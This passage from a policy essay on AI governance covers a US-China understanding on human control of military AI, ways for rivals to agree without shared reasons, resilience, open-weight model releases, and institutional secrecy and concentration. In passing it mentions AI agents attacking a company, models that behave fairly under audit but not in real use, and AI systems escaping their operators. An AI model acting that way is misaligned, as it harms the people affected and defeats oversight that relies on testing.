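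The participants also described the outcome differently. Trump told NBC that "minimum guardrails" would be good but that the leaders "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better communication about safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it includes no specific commitment about weapons.

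Bessent reported such a commitment the next day, but worded it in more than one way. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. Udinmwen noted at the end of November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

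The incident channel is almost as vague. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would count, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. If OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face again, officials in Washington would have to decide whether to alert Beijing to an attack on an American company, and nothing the two governments have published would help them. The agreement shows that rivals can support a common measure for different reasons, but it does not yet show that they can operate it together.

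### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such an arrangement an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people accept a measure without agreeing on the principle behind it. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Its drafters came from religious, liberal and socialist traditions and could not have agreed on a justification for it.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to the dispute between people who study AI's near-term effects and those who study its long-term effects. They recommend it only when both sides share an urgent practical problem and their underlying disagreement is hard to resolve, either because the evidence will not arrive soon or because nobody has time to work through it. Whether a superintelligence would seek power is hard to resolve in this way, and finding out what a new model can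 do before millions of people use it is arguably an urgent problem that both sides share.

They argue for cooperation on the grounds that officials listen more to experts who speak together, and that public quarrels lead officials to treat experts as just another set of interest groups. They cite a 2003 dispute between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley that turned into a caricature of their field. Their contrasting example is a community of natural and social scientists who agreed in the 1950s and 1960s that anti-ballistic missile systems were dangerous. These scientists built links with officials and with Soviet scientists, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty that limited such systems.

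These are selected examples, and the superpowers had other reasons to limit missile defences, including the cost. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because its government had come to see smaller states and terrorists as the main missile threat and wanted defences against them. A measure that people support for different reasons can lose support when any of those reasons changes. If American officials decided that China was using incident reports to learn about frontier models, they could abandon the channel even if they were as worried as ever about accidents.

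Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, propose a more demanding form of cooperation called "critical bridging". Researchers from AI ethics and AI safety record what they cannot agree on instead of setting it aside, define problems that concern both fields, and then build tests, standards or policy proposals together. Only 59 of the 3,555 papers Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied did this. They do not ask the two fields to merge or adopt the same values, and they think separate lines of research may be worth keeping.

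Critical bridging might suit the problem of checking whether a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. A hiring tool built on a frontier model might treat groups equally when an auditor feeds it invented résumés but not when it handles real ones. Researchers who look for hidden goals in models face the same difficulty. A test that used realistic, unannounced cases could serve both the auditors and these researchers, even if they never agreed on how likely extinction is. They would still have to decide whose cases to run first.

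### Resilience and its costs

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan offer another basis for agreement in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks.

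They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, as the most neglected defence. A hospital that can switch to clean backup systems within an hour is safer whether the attacker is a criminal, a foreign army or an AI system that has escaped its operators, so people who disagree about which attacker is likely can all support the backups. Such measures are also useful if the most alarming forecasts are wrong.

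MIRI would not be satisfied with resilience, because backups are no use against a superintelligence that can defeat every human defence. The case for relying on resilience is strongest if dangerous abilities spread slowly enough for hospitals, banks and governments to adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan have reason to expect organisations to adopt AI slowly, but an attacker does not have to wait for its victims to reorganise. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not need any workplace to adopt them before they attacked Hugging Face. Slow adoption can therefore also mean that defences arrive late.

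Framings that support the same measure may also disagree about who should pay for it. If a developer releases a dangerous model and hospitals respond by buying better backups, patients or taxpayers cover a cost that the developer created. Someone worried about catastrophe or cybercrime might still count the backups as a success. An advocate of the accountability framing would want the developer to pay, and an advocate of the distributive framing would ask about clinics that cannot afford backups.

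Broad coalitions often hide losses like these. The AI Act, for example, classifies many systems used in asylum and border control as high risk. This appears to benefit immigrants, whom Gebru and colleagues listed among those AI already harms, but the authorities register these systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. Governments that wanted effective border control and legislators who wanted rules for AI could both support this compromise, while immigrants and their lawyers lost a way to find out which systems were being used on them.

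Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when camps merely coexist, one can use the other's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing its own methods or priorities. Mapping disagreements, as they propose, would help expose this but might also prevent some agreements. For example, a minister who has to announce which supporters a bill will hurt may lose their votes. Stix and Maas accept more ambiguity to get something done. Neither paper tests its approach on real legislation, so it is unclear which produces better laws.

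### Open-weight models

Leaving the reasons vague does not avoid every disagreement, because a developer must eventually make certain choices. The clearest example is whether to publish a model's weights. Anyone who downloads them can run the model without its safeguards, and nobody can take the copies back.

| Framing | Reason to publish the weights | Reason to keep them closed | Rule it might support |
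|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Independent researchers can study the model's internal workings | No one can switch off every copy | Publish weak models; prohibit release above a danger threshold |
| Accountability | Auditors do not need the company's permission | A victim may not be able to find whoever changed the model | Publish with documentation and a company that remains liable |
| Competition | Other countries build on one's own technology | Rivals get an expensive model free | Publish older models; guard the best |
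| Distributive | Poorer countries can adapt a model without depending on its maker | The same countries may be least able to withstand misuse | Publish, with help to run models and repair defences |

Each framing contains arguments for and against openness, so a person's definition of the problem is not enough to predict their view. The June withdrawal strengthened the distributive case for openness. A foreign business that relied on Anthropic's models could lose them because of a decision in Washington, while one that had downloaded a model's weights could have kept using them. The misalignment framing's main objection to openness is also that downloaded weights can't be withdrawn, because a government that found a dangerous fault in an open model could not force its withdrawal.

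Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. Well-staffed hospitals need two months to repair their systems, other hospitals need nine, and a rival will publish an equally capable model in six months whatever happens. If the developer publishes its model now, the well-staffed hospitals are exposed for two months and the others for nine. If it keeps the weights closed for six months and gives the hospitals access through its own servers, the well-staffed hospitals are never exposed and the others are exposed for three months. If the rival were one month away, waiting would shorten each group's exposure by only one month.

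Whether to restrict the release of a model's weights depends on how much danger the release would add to what already exists. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls this "marginal risk". Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also publish weights, so an American ban would not eliminate open models. This is a good argument against banning the release of a model that is no better than those already available, but it is a weaker basis for a general policy. If every developer compares its model with the last one published, each release may add only a little risk while the total keeps rising.

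The comparison also does nothing for people who lose from the delay. Researchers in Accra who wanted to adapt the model would wait six months, and the slower hospitals would still face three months of danger. Money for repairs would help those hospitals more than a slightly longer delay. A fixed publication date would at least assure the researchers that the delay was temporary.

As a compromise, the EU AI Act exempts open models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, in which case they face the same duties as closed models. This places few duties on beneficial small models, but the Act doesn't explain how a developer could keep reducing the risks of a model after thousands of people have downloaded it.

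### Secrecy, speed and concentration

The same disputes recur in the way institutions operate, even where people agree that an institution should exist.

| Choice | Case for the first option | Case for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy or publicity | Detailed test results could teach attackers or help a rival | People cannot contest a decision they know nothing about |
| Speed or participation | An escaped model or a rival may not wait for a hearing | Officials in a hurry overlook people who would have objected |
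| Concentration or access | Inspectors can watch a few sites more easily than thousands | Whoever runs those sites can exclude everyone else |

The case for secrecy depends partly on which details are withheld. A government that tests a model's ability to design weapons has good reason to withhold the successful answers, but much less reason to withhold the threshold for blocking a release, the number of models it has blocked, or the name of the official responsible. The American release framework would be easier to defend if the government published the last three. Secrecy is harder to judge in an incident channel between rival governments, because each may report accidents honestly only if the other keeps the reports private. A third country whose networks were also at risk would then depend on one of them to pass on the warning.

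Advocates of competition want data centres built quickly, while people who fear misalignment want the power to stop a dangerous model within seconds. Only the second kind of speed is compatible with wide participation, provided the participation happens first. A legislature can spend a year deciding who may order a shutdown and on what evidence, and the official can then act at once. Hearings for families living near a proposed data centre delay construction, because they are of little use afterwards. In the discussion moderated by Hendrix, Kat Duffy argued that openness, due process and accountability are among America's historical strengths, and that the country would lead best by relying on them. If that is right, consulting people may sometimes help the United States win. But Duffy's argument is about the long run, and it is little help to an official who has 30 days to examine a model.

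Concentration is the hardest of these conflicts to ease, because the measures that make AI easier to monitor also create a gatekeeper. Governments could keep the sites few but share control of them. They did something similar with communications satellites in 1964, when they founded the jointly owned Intelsat instead of each launching its own network. Smaller countries got a service they could not have built and a formal share in decisions. But votes depended on investment, and the United States began with a majority. For poor countries to have real influence over shared AI facilities, the countries paying for the chips would have to accept a different voting rule.
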